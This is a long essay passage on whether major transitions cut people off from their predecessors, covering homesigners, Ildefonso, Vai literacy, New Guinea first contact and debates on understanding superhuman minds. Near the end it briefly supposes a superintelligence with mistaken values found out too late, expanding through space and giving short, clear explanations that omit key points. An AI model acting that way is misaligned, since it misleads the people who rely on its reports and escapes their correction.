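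*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never joined the signing community and still used homesign. These adults were as good as the comparison groups at working out what another person could see. They also understood that a photograph can be out of date after someone moves the object it shows. But they did not succeed on the false-belief tasks, despite a lifetime of watching other people. They may have done better with outdated photographs than with outdated beliefs because they could look at the photographs.

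Other evidence suggests that people can track others' beliefs to some extent without language. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old babies look longer when someone searches for a toy in a place where she has no reason to expect it, as though this surprised them. Other researchers have repeated such results only some of the time. If the findings are right, the older Nicaraguan signers may have had a rough sense of what others believed, but not one they could use reliably to choose an ending for a story.

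Performance doesn't always track language ability. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on several harder tasks, and neither their signing skill nor the age at which they learned to sign made a measurable difference. The review criticises the study because the groups also differed on its control questions, and because the written format may have tested reading.

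The Nicaraguan study is also small. The signers weren't randomly assigned to cohorts, and the older ones may have improved partly because they had seen a similar task before. Still, it's unusually good evidence for this question because it includes the same people before and after the change. The older signers had lacked an ability that the younger ones had, and some of them acquired it in adulthood.

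The language gap did not cut the older signers off from the younger ones. The two groups belonged to the same community and could hold a conversation, although the older signers might not have followed all the gossip, because much of it is about who doesn't know what. Someone who misses such points can still talk about everyday matters such as work, food and bus fares.

### Ildefonso

The older signers had always had some language, but Ildefonso, a deaf man from Mexico, had none until he was 27. His hearing parents could not teach him to sign, according to Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010). Susan Schaller met him while working as a sign-language interpreter in the United States, and described teaching him in her book *A Man Without Words*.

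At first he copied her signs without realising that they meant anything. She stopped teaching him directly and gave lessons to an imaginary pupil in an empty chair while he watched. After many days, he suddenly understood that things have names. He pointed at the table, the door and the window, wanting the sign for each. He eventually became a fluent signer.

According to Schaller, he had noticed that other people could do something he couldn't, and had concluded that he was stupid. He didn't know that sound existed, so he could tell that he was missing something but not what it was. But he lived among people who talked, whereas the last generation before language would have had nobody to compare themselves with.

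Schaller later met other deaf adults without language, some of them Ildefonso's friends. According to Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* (1994), she saw them mend broken locks, handle money, play cards and entertain each other with long stories in mime. They could communicate a good deal if they had time and could act out what they meant. A promise to repay a loan after the harvest is much harder to mime than a story about being chased by the police.

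Schaller often asked Ildefonso what his life had been like without language. She said on Radiolab (2010) that the closest he came to an answer was to say that he didn't know or remember, and to tell her, "I think differently now." He could no longer recall his own earlier way of thinking, which suggests that those who come after a transition can also be cut off from those before it.

His answer has other possible explanations. He might have remembered quite well but been unable to put it into signs, or he might have been unwilling to revisit a miserable time. He might also have forgotten in the ordinary way, since few adults can describe how they thought before they could read. Even if he had forgotten how it felt, that doesn't mean he was unable to understand it. He could still report what he had believed about himself, and he knew better than almost anyone what a person without language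 needs to be shown.

Nearly everything known about him comes from Schaller, who was his teacher and friend and doesn't claim to be a linguist. Mackenzie's philosophy thesis about him, *From Languageless Interaction to Enlanguaged Interaction* (1999), relies mainly on Schaller's book. Nobody tested him before his first lesson, so nobody can measure how much language changed his thinking. At least one academic critic, Tesak, urged readers to treat Schaller's book with the greatest caution.

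Others have shared Ildefonso's situation. Indiana Daily Student's *Susan Schaller to speak about ‘Languagelessness’* (2008) reports that Schaller had by then met about 100 people without language, and Los Angeles Times' *A Man Without Words* (1995) says that such cases are all too common among poor deaf people. Researchers could find out whether Ildefonso's answer was typical by testing more of these people before and after they learn to sign.

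### Who was cut off from whom?

Of the five kinds of being cut off, the evidence best supports a failure of understanding, mainly by people without language of those who have it. People with little or no language miss much of what others do with it, including much of what they believe. The failure is partial, and people with modern brains can overcome it, even in adulthood. If Chomsky is right about Prometheus, Prometheus's parents could not have overcome it, but no living case resembles theirs.

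People who can't reason about false beliefs get only some predictions wrong. Someone who expects the boy to look in the box is wrong only because he doesn't know his toy is there. If nobody had moved it, she would be right. Such people should therefore predict their neighbours well most of the time but badly when someone is confused or lying, which would give an advantage to a speaker who wanted to cheat them.

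The evidence suggests that some communication was still possible. Ildefonso's friends told each other stories, and Schaller communicated with him before he knew a single word. But communication was limited in both directions. A fluent signer can't explain next year's harvest loan to someone who has only mime, and Ildefonso could not explain his former way of thinking to Schaller.

The example of language counts most heavily against the idea that people on either side of a major transition can't live together. Deaf people without language grow up in talking families, and Nicaragua's older and younger signers shared a community. Prometheus, the hypothetical first person with the capacity for language, must have had children with someone who lacked it, if he existed. But living together isn't guaranteed to be fair or to last. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after several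 thousand years of contact with modern humans, and nobody knows whether language had anything to do with it.

There is very little evidence about shared values. Ildefonso still cared about his friends after he learned to sign, which is slight evidence against the view that a new way of thinking destroys sympathy for those who lack it. The DNA shows that some people brought up children who were part Neanderthal, but not how they felt about the Neanderthal parent.

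When speakers try to understand people without language, their main difficulty is imagining life without words. Even Ildefonso, who had lived that way for 27 years, couldn't describe it. Schaller had no such experience, but she understood him well enough to work out what he was missing and how to show it to him.

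## Did farming, writing or industry cut people off from their predecessors?

Farming, writing and industry left much better evidence than the first words did. People who lived through industrialisation described it, and researchers have compared people who can read with neighbours who can't. If major changes usually cut people off from their predecessors, these cases should show it.

### Three rates of growth

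Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, uses "singularity" to mean a sudden jump in the rate of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate. The last column of the table shows the growth a person would see in a sixty-year life.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Growth in 60 years |
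|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 0.02 per cent |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times | 5 per cent |
| Industry, from the last few centuries | about 15 years | about 60 times | 16-fold |

Hanson thinks another jump of similar size may be coming. Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's range is shorter, from a week to a month, probably because he based it on his earlier work on the same data, where the industrial economy's underlying doubling time is only about six years.

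The early figures are rough. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) started from a series by Brad DeLong, who estimated world output largely from population, reasoning that most people in the past lived close to subsistence. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. He later conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

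Hanson opens his magazine article by claiming that our economy "would stupefy a Roman merchant" as much as Rome's would have confounded a caveman. He soon called this opening a bit too bold, but the milder draft he then quoted softened only the forecast about our grandchildren. Growth rates don't show whether a visitor from the past would be stupefied. A village that goes from ten potters to twenty doubles its output of pots, but a visitor from the year before would have nothing new to understand. Writing gave people a great deal to learn, yet Hanson lists it with fire and computers among the inventions that did not change the growth rate of their era.

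A jump in growth doesn't require a new kind of mind either. Hanson expects the next one to come from scanning human brains and running copies of them on computers. Such a copy could do only what the original brain could, though perhaps faster. He expects growth to speed up because people could make new workers much faster than they can raise a child, those workers would become cheaper as quickly as computers do, and computers would improve faster as the economy put more resources into developing them.

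Growth rates show roughly how much time people have to adjust. A farmer of 3000 BC could teach his grandson nearly everything the boy would need to know. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

Hanson estimated how far each new way of life replaced the old one. He found that farming mostly replaced hunting, because the two competed for land and workers. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factory methods improved farms. In his model, farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming became the larger part of the world economy, around 5000 BC. Foragers who lived near farmers therefore had many generations to learn how farming worked, and their main difficulty was losing the land they hunted on.

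### The case for a literate mind

The anthropologist Jack Goody thought writing had changed how people reason. In a 1963 article with the literary scholar Ian Watt, he gave the example of Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a story in which the kingdom's founder had seven sons, one for each of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had had five sons.

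A story that exists only in memory can change to suit the present without anyone lying, because nobody can check it against the version their grandparents told. Once a version is written down, someone can compare it with a later one and notice where they disagree. Goody believed that such comparisons had helped to make history, logic and science possible.

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that people without writing have to think in forms they can remember, such as proverbs and stories with vivid characters, because they can't look back at the earlier steps of an argument. He concluded that writing "restructures consciousness".

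Ong also thought that writing changes how people talk. Logan (2024), in *Verbal Language, Secondary Perception and the Emergence of Artistic Expression*, explains Ong's distinction between primary orality, the speech of a culture that has no writing, and secondary orality, the speech of a culture that does. If Ong is right, a reader can't discover what primary orality is like by putting down her book, so she may be cut off from her ancestors.

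The study of Homer supports him up to a point. For centuries, many scholars assumed that Homer composed in writing, and they struggled to explain why he repeated so many phrases. In the 1930s Milman Parry recorded Yugoslav singers, many of them unable to read, who composed long epics from stock phrases as they performed. He argued that Homer's poems came from a similar tradition. So literate scholars had long misunderstood oral poetry, but one of them came to understand it better by listening to people who still practised it.

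Ong relied heavily on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria for evidence about reasoning. Luria visited villages in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s, where he told people that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man who couldn't read replied that he had seen only a black bear, and that people like him spoke only of what they had seen. He may not have been used to this kind of puzzle, but he may also have followed the logic and been unwilling to state as fact something he had only heard from a stranger.

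Most of the villagers who gave the expected answer had some schooling and could also read, and pupils practise answering questions about things they have never seen. Patricia Greenfield's research in Senegal had the same weakness. She found that schoolchildren could explain why they had grouped certain pictures together, whereas unschooled children had difficulty, and she attributed the difference largely to written language. Some other part of schooling might have caused it.

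### Readers who had never been to school

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole were able to study reading separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, with a sign for each syllable, and they taught it to each other at home. According to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), Scribner and Cole planned the project with Luria's expedition in mind. They did their fieldwork between 1973 and 1978 and published the full results as a book in 1981.

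LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's laboratory, reports that about 20 per cent of the people surveyed could read Vai. About 16 per cent could read some Arabic, mostly for the Qur'an, and about 6 per cent had learned to read English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who could read but had never been to school with neighbours who had been to school and could read, and with neighbours who had never been to school and could not read.

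In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe how they began by giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks like those other psychologists had based their claims about writing on. People with more years of schooling did better, but those who could read only Vai did no better than those who couldn't read at all.

Next, the researchers tested whether readers understood language itself better. They asked people to define words, distinguish a thing from its name and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers were somewhat better at explaining the grammatical mistakes, but this was the only clear gain. The laboratory's history suggests that they did better on this task because they often discuss whether a phrase in a letter is "proper" Vai.

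Scribner and Cole then changed their method, watching what people did with the script and designing tests that needed the same skills. Vai readers mostly wrote letters, which taxis carried from town to town. A letter writer has to tell a distant reader things that someone in the same room could see. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Vai readers gave much more of the necessary information than non-readers, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They also usually began by saying what sort of game it was, as Vai letters begin with their purpose.

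Scribner and Cole based another test on how hard the script is to read. It has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, which can change a word's meaning, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. In the test, advanced readers understood recordings of sentences broken into separate syllables better than anyone else did. When the recordings paused only between whole words, reading gave no advantage.

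These gains are real, and people could use them outside reading and writing, but they are narrow. On every task, some people who couldn't read scored as well as those who could. Learning to read made Vai men better at explaining board games, but it did not give them a kind of reasoning that men who couldn't read lacked.

A defender of Goody can reply that the Vai made little use of their script. They had no tradition of producing texts for a wide public, and no traditional occupation required reading. Scribner and Cole partly agree, and expect that people who use writing for many purposes will develop broader skills, perhaps broad enough to look like a general ability. They also warn against confusing the effects of writing over history with the effects of learning to read on one person.

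With this distinction, much of Goody's argument still holds, since an archive can improve a society's knowledge of its past even if most people can't use it. But the distinction also weakens the claim that writing cut people off from their predecessors, because if the difference lies mainly in the archive, people who can't read can benefit when somebody reads to them. For example, Goody, Cole and Scribner studied a Vai Muslim association that had a written constitution. A member who couldn't read it could still listen to a rule and object to it.

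### A singularity that ended in 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues, half in jest, that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the close of 1918. He says this period fits the usual description of a singularity because technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed beyond recognition, and people overcame old limits of space and time.

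His most interesting item is inhuman intelligence. He says that markets and bureaucracies are vast information-processing systems that spread wherever they can and treat people as disposable. He calls them "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

If Shalizi is right, a singularity need not cut anyone off. Readers today still enjoy *Pride and Prejudice*, which Jane Austen published in 1813. They may need a note to explain why a cousin will inherit the Bennets' house, but they can then see why Mrs Bennet is worried. So we understand people from early in the change quite well, though it is harder to know how well they would have understood us. Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain to our time, but someone who died in 1750 would be a better test, because Twain was born in 1835 and grew up with steamboats.

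DeLong says in *As Cosma Shalizi says the Singularity* that even in the oldest professions, the rhythm of work is now almost unrecognizable compared with that of our ancestors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar remark. But people can understand things they don't at first recognize. A mapmaker from 1750 would have no idea why his modern successor typed all day, but he would understand once she showed him the map.

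Shalizi's argument works only if "singularity" means very rapid and disorienting change. Vinge's definition requires minds greater than human, and he could fairly deny that a stock exchange has such a mind. *Vico's Singularity*, a later essay on the same theme, takes the strangeness more seriously and says that people have made a world "impervious to their understanding". This may be true of the world economy, which nobody fully understands. But this affects everyone in that economy, including the people who run it, so it isn't a barrier between earlier people and later ones.

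### First contact in the highlands

In 1930 the Australian prospector Michael Leahy walked into the mountains of New Guinea to look for gold. About a million people lived in the interior, which Australians had thought was almost empty. They farmed, kept pigs and used stone axes, and most had never heard of the Europeans on the coast. Fifty years later the filmmakers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed survivors from both sides for a film and a book, both called *First Contact*.

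Many highlanders first took the white strangers for dead relatives. One man explained that his people believed the dead turned white and went to another place, so when white people arrived, it seemed natural to suppose that the dead had come back. His account, from a book by Jared Diamond, appears in *1920s & 1930s* (2015). People could test this mistaken theory. The Los Angeles Times' *Voices of Ancestors Sing Across Time* describes another early meeting in the highlands, at which an old man rubbed an anthropologist's leg to see whether the white was paint.

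In notes on the book *First Contact*, the blogger mindstalk (2016) says that the highlanders took "a while" to decide whether the strangers were human, but were much quicker to make use of the strangers' wealth and judge how dangerous they were. So the highlanders could deal sensibly with the newcomers before settling that question.

World Rainforest Movement's *First contact in Papua New Guinea* describes the incomprehension on both sides as "almost complete". In 1933, for example, a crowd began snatching goods from an expedition's porters, and someone in the party opened fire, killing three men. A witness remembered thinking that lightning had come down to eat people. But the same account also reports that many communities tried to keep the visitors from moving on, because they correctly predicted that their enemies would then get the shells and steel.

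The Australians often understood less. Later in the 1930s, a government patrol met the Etoro, who thought its members were spirits and believed that accepting gifts from spirits could end the world. The patrol had far better technology but didn't know about this belief, which was common knowledge among the Etoro. It kept offering gifts, which frightened them more each time. Soon afterwards, in a confused encounter, someone from the patrol shot an Etoro dead.

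The highlanders eventually learned a great deal. According to mindstalk, many of them wanted to delay Papua New Guinea's independence, which came in 1975, because they feared that the coastal peoples would dominate the new country. This was a shrewd judgement about national politics only forty-five years after Leahy arrived, and some of them could remember seeing him.

However, the interviews don't show exactly how quickly the highlanders adapted. Most of those still alive had been children or teenagers in the 1930s, and they had spent fifty years making sense of what they saw. The interviews are good evidence that people can cross a very large technical gap within one lifetime, but weaker evidence about the first few weeks, which would matter most in a hard takeoff.

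### Gold and land

People can understand newcomers well and still be harmed by them. The Cherokee of the southeastern United States understood the Americans very well. In the 1820s they adopted a script invented by Sequoyah, a Cherokee, wrote a constitution modelled partly on the American one, and started a newspaper in Cherokee and English. They fought Georgia in the American courts, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But settlers wanted the land, and prospectors had found gold on it. In 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee out, and perhaps 4,000 Cherokee died.

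The highlanders understood far less at first, yet those who worked for Leahy's expeditions didn't lose their land. mindstalk suspects that the prospectors would have behaved worse if they had found a major goldfield. Other colonists wanted the highlanders' labour. A 1936 newspaper editorial complained that New Guineans made poor labourers because they all owned fertile land and so didn't fear losing their jobs. Colonial officials later introduced a poll tax payable only in Australian money, which pushed people into paid work.

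How the stronger side treated the weaker depended largely on what it wanted. Understanding can still help. If the crowd in 1933 had known what a rifle was, three men might have lived. But the Cherokee lost their land even though they understood what was happening and could explain in good legal English why it was wrong.

### Equal brains

A defender of Vinge can accept all of this, because Romans, Vai farmers, New Guinea highlanders and Australian prospectors all had the same kind of brain. Their cases are relevant to people like Mark Twain, whom a patient guide could bring up to date, but not to a mind as different as a goldfish's. A reader who commented on Hanson's blog similarly suggested that the evolution of humans may be the only past singularity, because it replaced the exchange of DNA with the exchange of thoughts in words, and later jumps in output changed nothing so basic.

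This is a good reply, but a defender who uses it can no longer cite farming, writing or industry as earlier examples of people being cut off, as Benzon does with writing. The only examples left are the change from animals to humans and perhaps the arrival of language, if language needed a new kind of brain.

The reply also doesn't help arguments based on the size of the change. In Vinge's novel, the character who explains humanity's disappearance reasons that after enough exponential progress, people's goals would be beyond our understanding. But highlanders with stone axes met men with aeroplanes, and within one lifetime the highlanders were arguing with them about independence. People can learn to deal with even a huge difference in technology, so the defender has to show that they couldn't do the same with the difference in minds.

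## Could humans understand a mind far more capable than their own?

Vinge's critics usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. But the commentators at the symposium Hanson organised in 1998 most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, as Vinge noted in his reply. If such minds are unknowable in principle, no amount of time, teaching or goodwill would let people understand them.

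### Why goldfish don't understand us

Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this assumes all creatures can be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. He thought goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Goldfish don't understand snails either, even though nobody thinks snails are more intelligent than goldfish.

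People can think in abstractions, and Hanson doubted that there is another threshold of the same kind above us. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between limited systems, such as a traffic light with its three messages, and general systems, such as English, that can express a huge range of claims. If people already have a general system, a more intelligent mind could probably explain its concepts to them, though it might take time. As an example of how quickly people learn strange ideas, Hanson cited quantum computers, about which researchers had learned a great deal in just a few years.

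He also said that even very stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. This supports his case less than it seems to, because tax software can correctly apply the rules on widows' pensions without understanding what a widow is. If superhuman concepts reached us only as rules to apply, we could use them without understanding them.

A better argument for Hanson's view is that following an idea can be much easier than finding it. Einstein needed about eight years to work out general relativity, and hardly anyone else alive could have done it, but physics students now learn it in one course. Similarly, it takes some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 does. So a mind could be far better than ours at finding ideas even if we could follow every idea it found.

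But Einstein and his students had very similar brains. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether measured in neurons or in the evolution needed to produce the difference. If he is right, the physics students are evidence only that people can understand explanations from a mind very slightly more capable than their own.

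### Vinge's second thoughts

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson, but he gave some reasons for his intuition. He warned that several of them depended on superhuman minds resembling distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. As an illustration, he attached an essay he had written in 1996, describing it, with a smiley face, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

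In the essay, Vinge imagines a worldwide network of billions of processors, many of them superhuman, whose selves constantly merge and divide. He compares them to bacteria, which pass genes between species, and to corporations, which can combine for a large project and break up afterwards. Someone who knows what a corporate merger is could follow much of this, but couldn't imagine being one of the selves that merge.

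Vinge had also come to think that a superhuman being might have a fairly ordinary self. Self-awareness is probably a very small part of what a human mind does. In a superhuman being, the self-aware part might be no deeper than ours, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition, because vast unconscious processing would supply it with answers. People could talk to such a being easily. But it might not know why it preferred one plan to another, just as a cook can't always say how she knew the soup needed lemon, and so it couldn't explain its reasons to them.

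Replying to the physicist Michael Nielsen, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as intelligent and might take it for a force of nature. This would be a more complete failure of understanding than the one in the goldfish comparison, because people would not try to understand a mind they did not suspect was there.

Hanson then said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of progress. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

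The stronger word reappears, however, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, where Brand summarises a talk by Vinge. Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable", although the wording may be Brand's. In a post to the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, Mitchell Porter, another of the commentators, made fun of how little evidence anyone had. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One of his results was that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible.

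### Ants and park benches

Hal Finney replied to the goldfish comparison with the example of insects, which predict people well enough to avoid them or live off them. He asked whether an insect's model of the world works about as well for people as for everything else the insect deals with, and he thought it did.

His test is easy to pass because it covers only what the insect tries to predict. Ants on a building site may pass it by avoiding every boot, until the builders pour concrete over the nest. The concrete matters more to the ants than all the boots did, but their model doesn't include it. A stricter test would measure how much of what affects the ants they can predict.

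Unlike the ants, people can ask what a more capable mind wants. Nick Bostrom doubted at the symposium that the future would be unpredictable, because he thought superhuman minds would have technology advanced enough to make the world fit their values, and anyone who knew those values could predict much of the result. He thought people could know them, because the creators of the first such mind would choose its values, and it would keep them unless the creators made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

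From this he derived what he called the track hypothesis. Fairly few values are likely to be popular among influential people when someone builds the first superintelligence. Each leads to its own final state, as a railway track leads to its terminus, so the world will probably end up in one of a few such states.

Bostrom recognised that knowing the final state might not help much. Even if people knew that a superhuman mind wanted to maximise pleasure, they might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would do it, or imagine what such pleasure would feel like. He granted that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But we might still predict many aspects of their behaviour and even their thinking.

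The hypothesis depends heavily on the creators not making a serious mistake. If they tried to build a mind that valued human happiness but built one that valued something slightly different, the world could end up in a state nobody had predicted. They might not find out until it was too late to fix the mistake.

Bostrom also made a prediction that depends much less on what a superintelligence values. He expected it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, whether that is making park benches or producing pleasure. An exception would be a mind that wanted only to prove one theorem and then switch itself off.

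### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument builds on the work of the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, given the right program and enough memory and time. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. A supercomputer is faster and holds more, but a laptop with enough storage could eventually do all the same calculations.

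Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A superhuman mind would be a physical process, so people with suitable computers could carry out the same computation. If the mind's advantage lay only in speed and memory, people could make up the difference with machines, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch argues that anyone who claims the mind has a further advantage, one that no amount of speed or memory could supply, is claiming that part of the world can't be explained. He considers that no better than believing in the supernatural.

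Deutsch could accept Vinge's claim that a dog would never reach a human insight, however fast its mind ran, because he doesn't think dogs are universal explainers. But he would deny that any mind could surpass human minds in the way human minds surpass those of dogs. In his view, every superhuman mind would be what Vinge calls weakly superhuman, with more speed and memory but no deeper kind of thought.

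However, a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions for manipulating the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Similarly, a person might work through a superhuman mind's program line by line and have no idea what the mind was thinking about.

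Turing's proof therefore covers only carrying out a computation. For people to understand it as well, Deutsch needs them to be able to explain anything that can be explained. The best evidence that they can is the success of science. People whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering have worked out what happens inside stars. Human understanding reaches far beyond what our ancestors needed, but nobody has proved that people can understand everything.

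### Concepts we can't form

In his 1989 article "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?", the philosopher Colin McGinn says that a mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey, for example, is cognitively closed to electrons. More facts about electrons wouldn't help, because the monkey can't form the concept. McGinn sees no reason why humans, whose brains also evolved, should be free of such limits.

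McGinn's main example is how brains produce consciousness. People observe their experiences through introspection and brain cells through their senses, but neither gives them access to both. He argues that no concept people could form from either source would explain the connection. He still believes that a natural explanation exists and that another kind of mind might grasp it. He can reject Deutsch's charge of believing in the supernatural because he attributes the limit to human minds, not to the world.

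The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them. People understand the question about consciousness well enough to have argued over it for centuries. If human limits are like the monkey's, the questions closed to us are ones nobody has ever thought of. This is a good objection to McGinn's example, but it doesn't settle whether such questions exist.

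People can also reason about things they can't picture. Nobody can visualise a four-dimensional cube, but a schoolchild can work out how many corners it has. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8. The number doubles each time, so a four-dimensional cube has 16. A mind that could visualise four dimensions might see this at a glance, but the child would have learned the same fact. For McGinn to be right, there must be some concepts that people can't reach even by indirect reasoning like this.

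It is hard to say what would count as evidence that humans couldn't understand a far more capable mind. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post of July 1998, discusses the idea that people can't understand the really important concepts about minds. Older researchers in the sciences of mind complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names, which this idea would explain. But researchers would also keep returning to the same concepts if they had already found most of the important ones, so the repetition alone doesn't show that any are beyond human understanding.

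Deutsch and McGinn might agree about what would happen but describe it differently. Suppose you could grasp a concept only by adding a new part to your brain. Deutsch could say that you had come to understand it with a suitable aid, while McGinn could say that you had exchanged a mind closed to the concept for one open to it.

### More than anyone has time to learn

Turing's result establishes equivalence only between machines with enough memory and time. In a 2017 essay, Kelly complains that believers in superhuman machines forget this condition. No real computer has infinite memory or time, and very different systems won't be equivalent if they have to keep up with events. Kelly was arguing that silicon machines won't think like people, but his point also applies to people trying to follow a machine's thinking. Suppose a superhuman mind performs a million billion simple steps a second,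 a common rough estimate for the human brain. A person working through those steps by hand, at one a second, would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thinking.

People normally understand things without following every step. A weather forecaster says that cold air is moving down from the north and leaves out the billions of calculations behind the forecast. How well people could follow a superhuman mind therefore depends partly on how much of its reasoning it could leave out of its explanations.

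Some reasoning is very hard to shorten. In the second half of the twentieth century, about a hundred mathematicians produced a proof that lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The list fits on a few pages, but the proof fills more than 10,000 pages across several hundred articles, and hardly anyone has read them all.

Hanson answered this too, arguing that each person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no member does. The proof is a good example, since at least one author understood each part. But many of those authors have died or retired, and others have spent decades writing a shorter version to preserve the knowledge.

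A group also has limits. If a million specialists each mastered 10,000 different pages of superhuman science, together they would cover ten billion pages. If a mind produced more than that, some pages would go unread, and few specialists would have time to check how the parts fit together.

Explanations can also be short, clear and false. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without trusting whoever suggested it. But if a superhuman mind gave us a one-page argument for reorganising the world's banks, we might follow every sentence and still miss what it left out. So people who rely on a summary need some reason to trust its author.

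### Predicting the winner

People can sometimes predict what a stronger mind will achieve without following its thinking. Yudkowsky illustrated this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player playing the former world champion Garry Kasparov can't predict his moves. If she could, she could play them herself and be as good as he is. But she can confidently predict that he will win.

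She also couldn't predict the moves of an opponent who chose them by rolling dice, but she would expect to win. So she can be equally unsure of two opponents' moves without being equally unsure of the results.

Chess organisations use the Elo rating system to turn this sort of expectation into a number. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, her expected score per game, where a draw counts as half a point, is

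E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 400 points, this gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in a hundred games. For a lead of 800, it gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99.

The formula uses ratings based on past results, so it can forecast scores between players who have never met without any information about how they play. If Ann is rated 400 points above Bob, and Bob 400 above Carl, Ann should score about 99 points in a hundred games against Carl, and none of the three needs to understand her strategy to predict this.

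Greater ability doesn't help in every game, though. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent. A clever mind also needs some means of acting. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives the example of Stephen Hawking and a cat. Hawking was much more intelligent than the cat, but he wasn't especially good at predicting what it would do, and his paralysis left him little power to control it.

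The forecast about Kasparov also assumes that he wants to win. Suppose a woman plays chess with her eight-year-old nephew, who is 800 points weaker. She may be trying to win or to let him win, and she is equally good at both. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she is trying to win, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. If she were so good that she always got the result she wanted, it would be exactly 0.70. So once she is this strong, learning what she wants improves the forecast much more than learning how well she plays.

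A chess game has only three possible results, so even someone who knows nothing about what a player wants can list them. Outside chess there is no such list, so people who know only that a superhuman mind is very good at getting what it wants can predict that it will succeed, but almost nothing else about the outcome.

Humans might still guess some of the steps a far more capable mind would take, even without knowing its goals. A chess player usually protects her queen whether she wants a quick win or a long, beautiful game, because the queen is useful for both. Bostrom's prediction about expansion through space relies on the same reasoning, that some steps are useful for many different goals. Such guesses can still be wrong, since a player who wanted her nephew to win might well give up her queen.

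### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Kelly thinks it makes no sense to ask about minds far above ours. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he says, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and there is no scientific evidence that such a ranking exists. Squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person. Kelly also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could be best at everything.

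Hanson had likewise argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and concluded that we could understand a wide variety of minds. Kelly expects the new minds to be alien, with ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, and describes them as outside our experience "but not necessarily 'above' it". So even if he is right that there is no single scale, we might fail to understand a machine because it was so unlike us, just as people already find an octopus harder to understand than a cleverer colleague.

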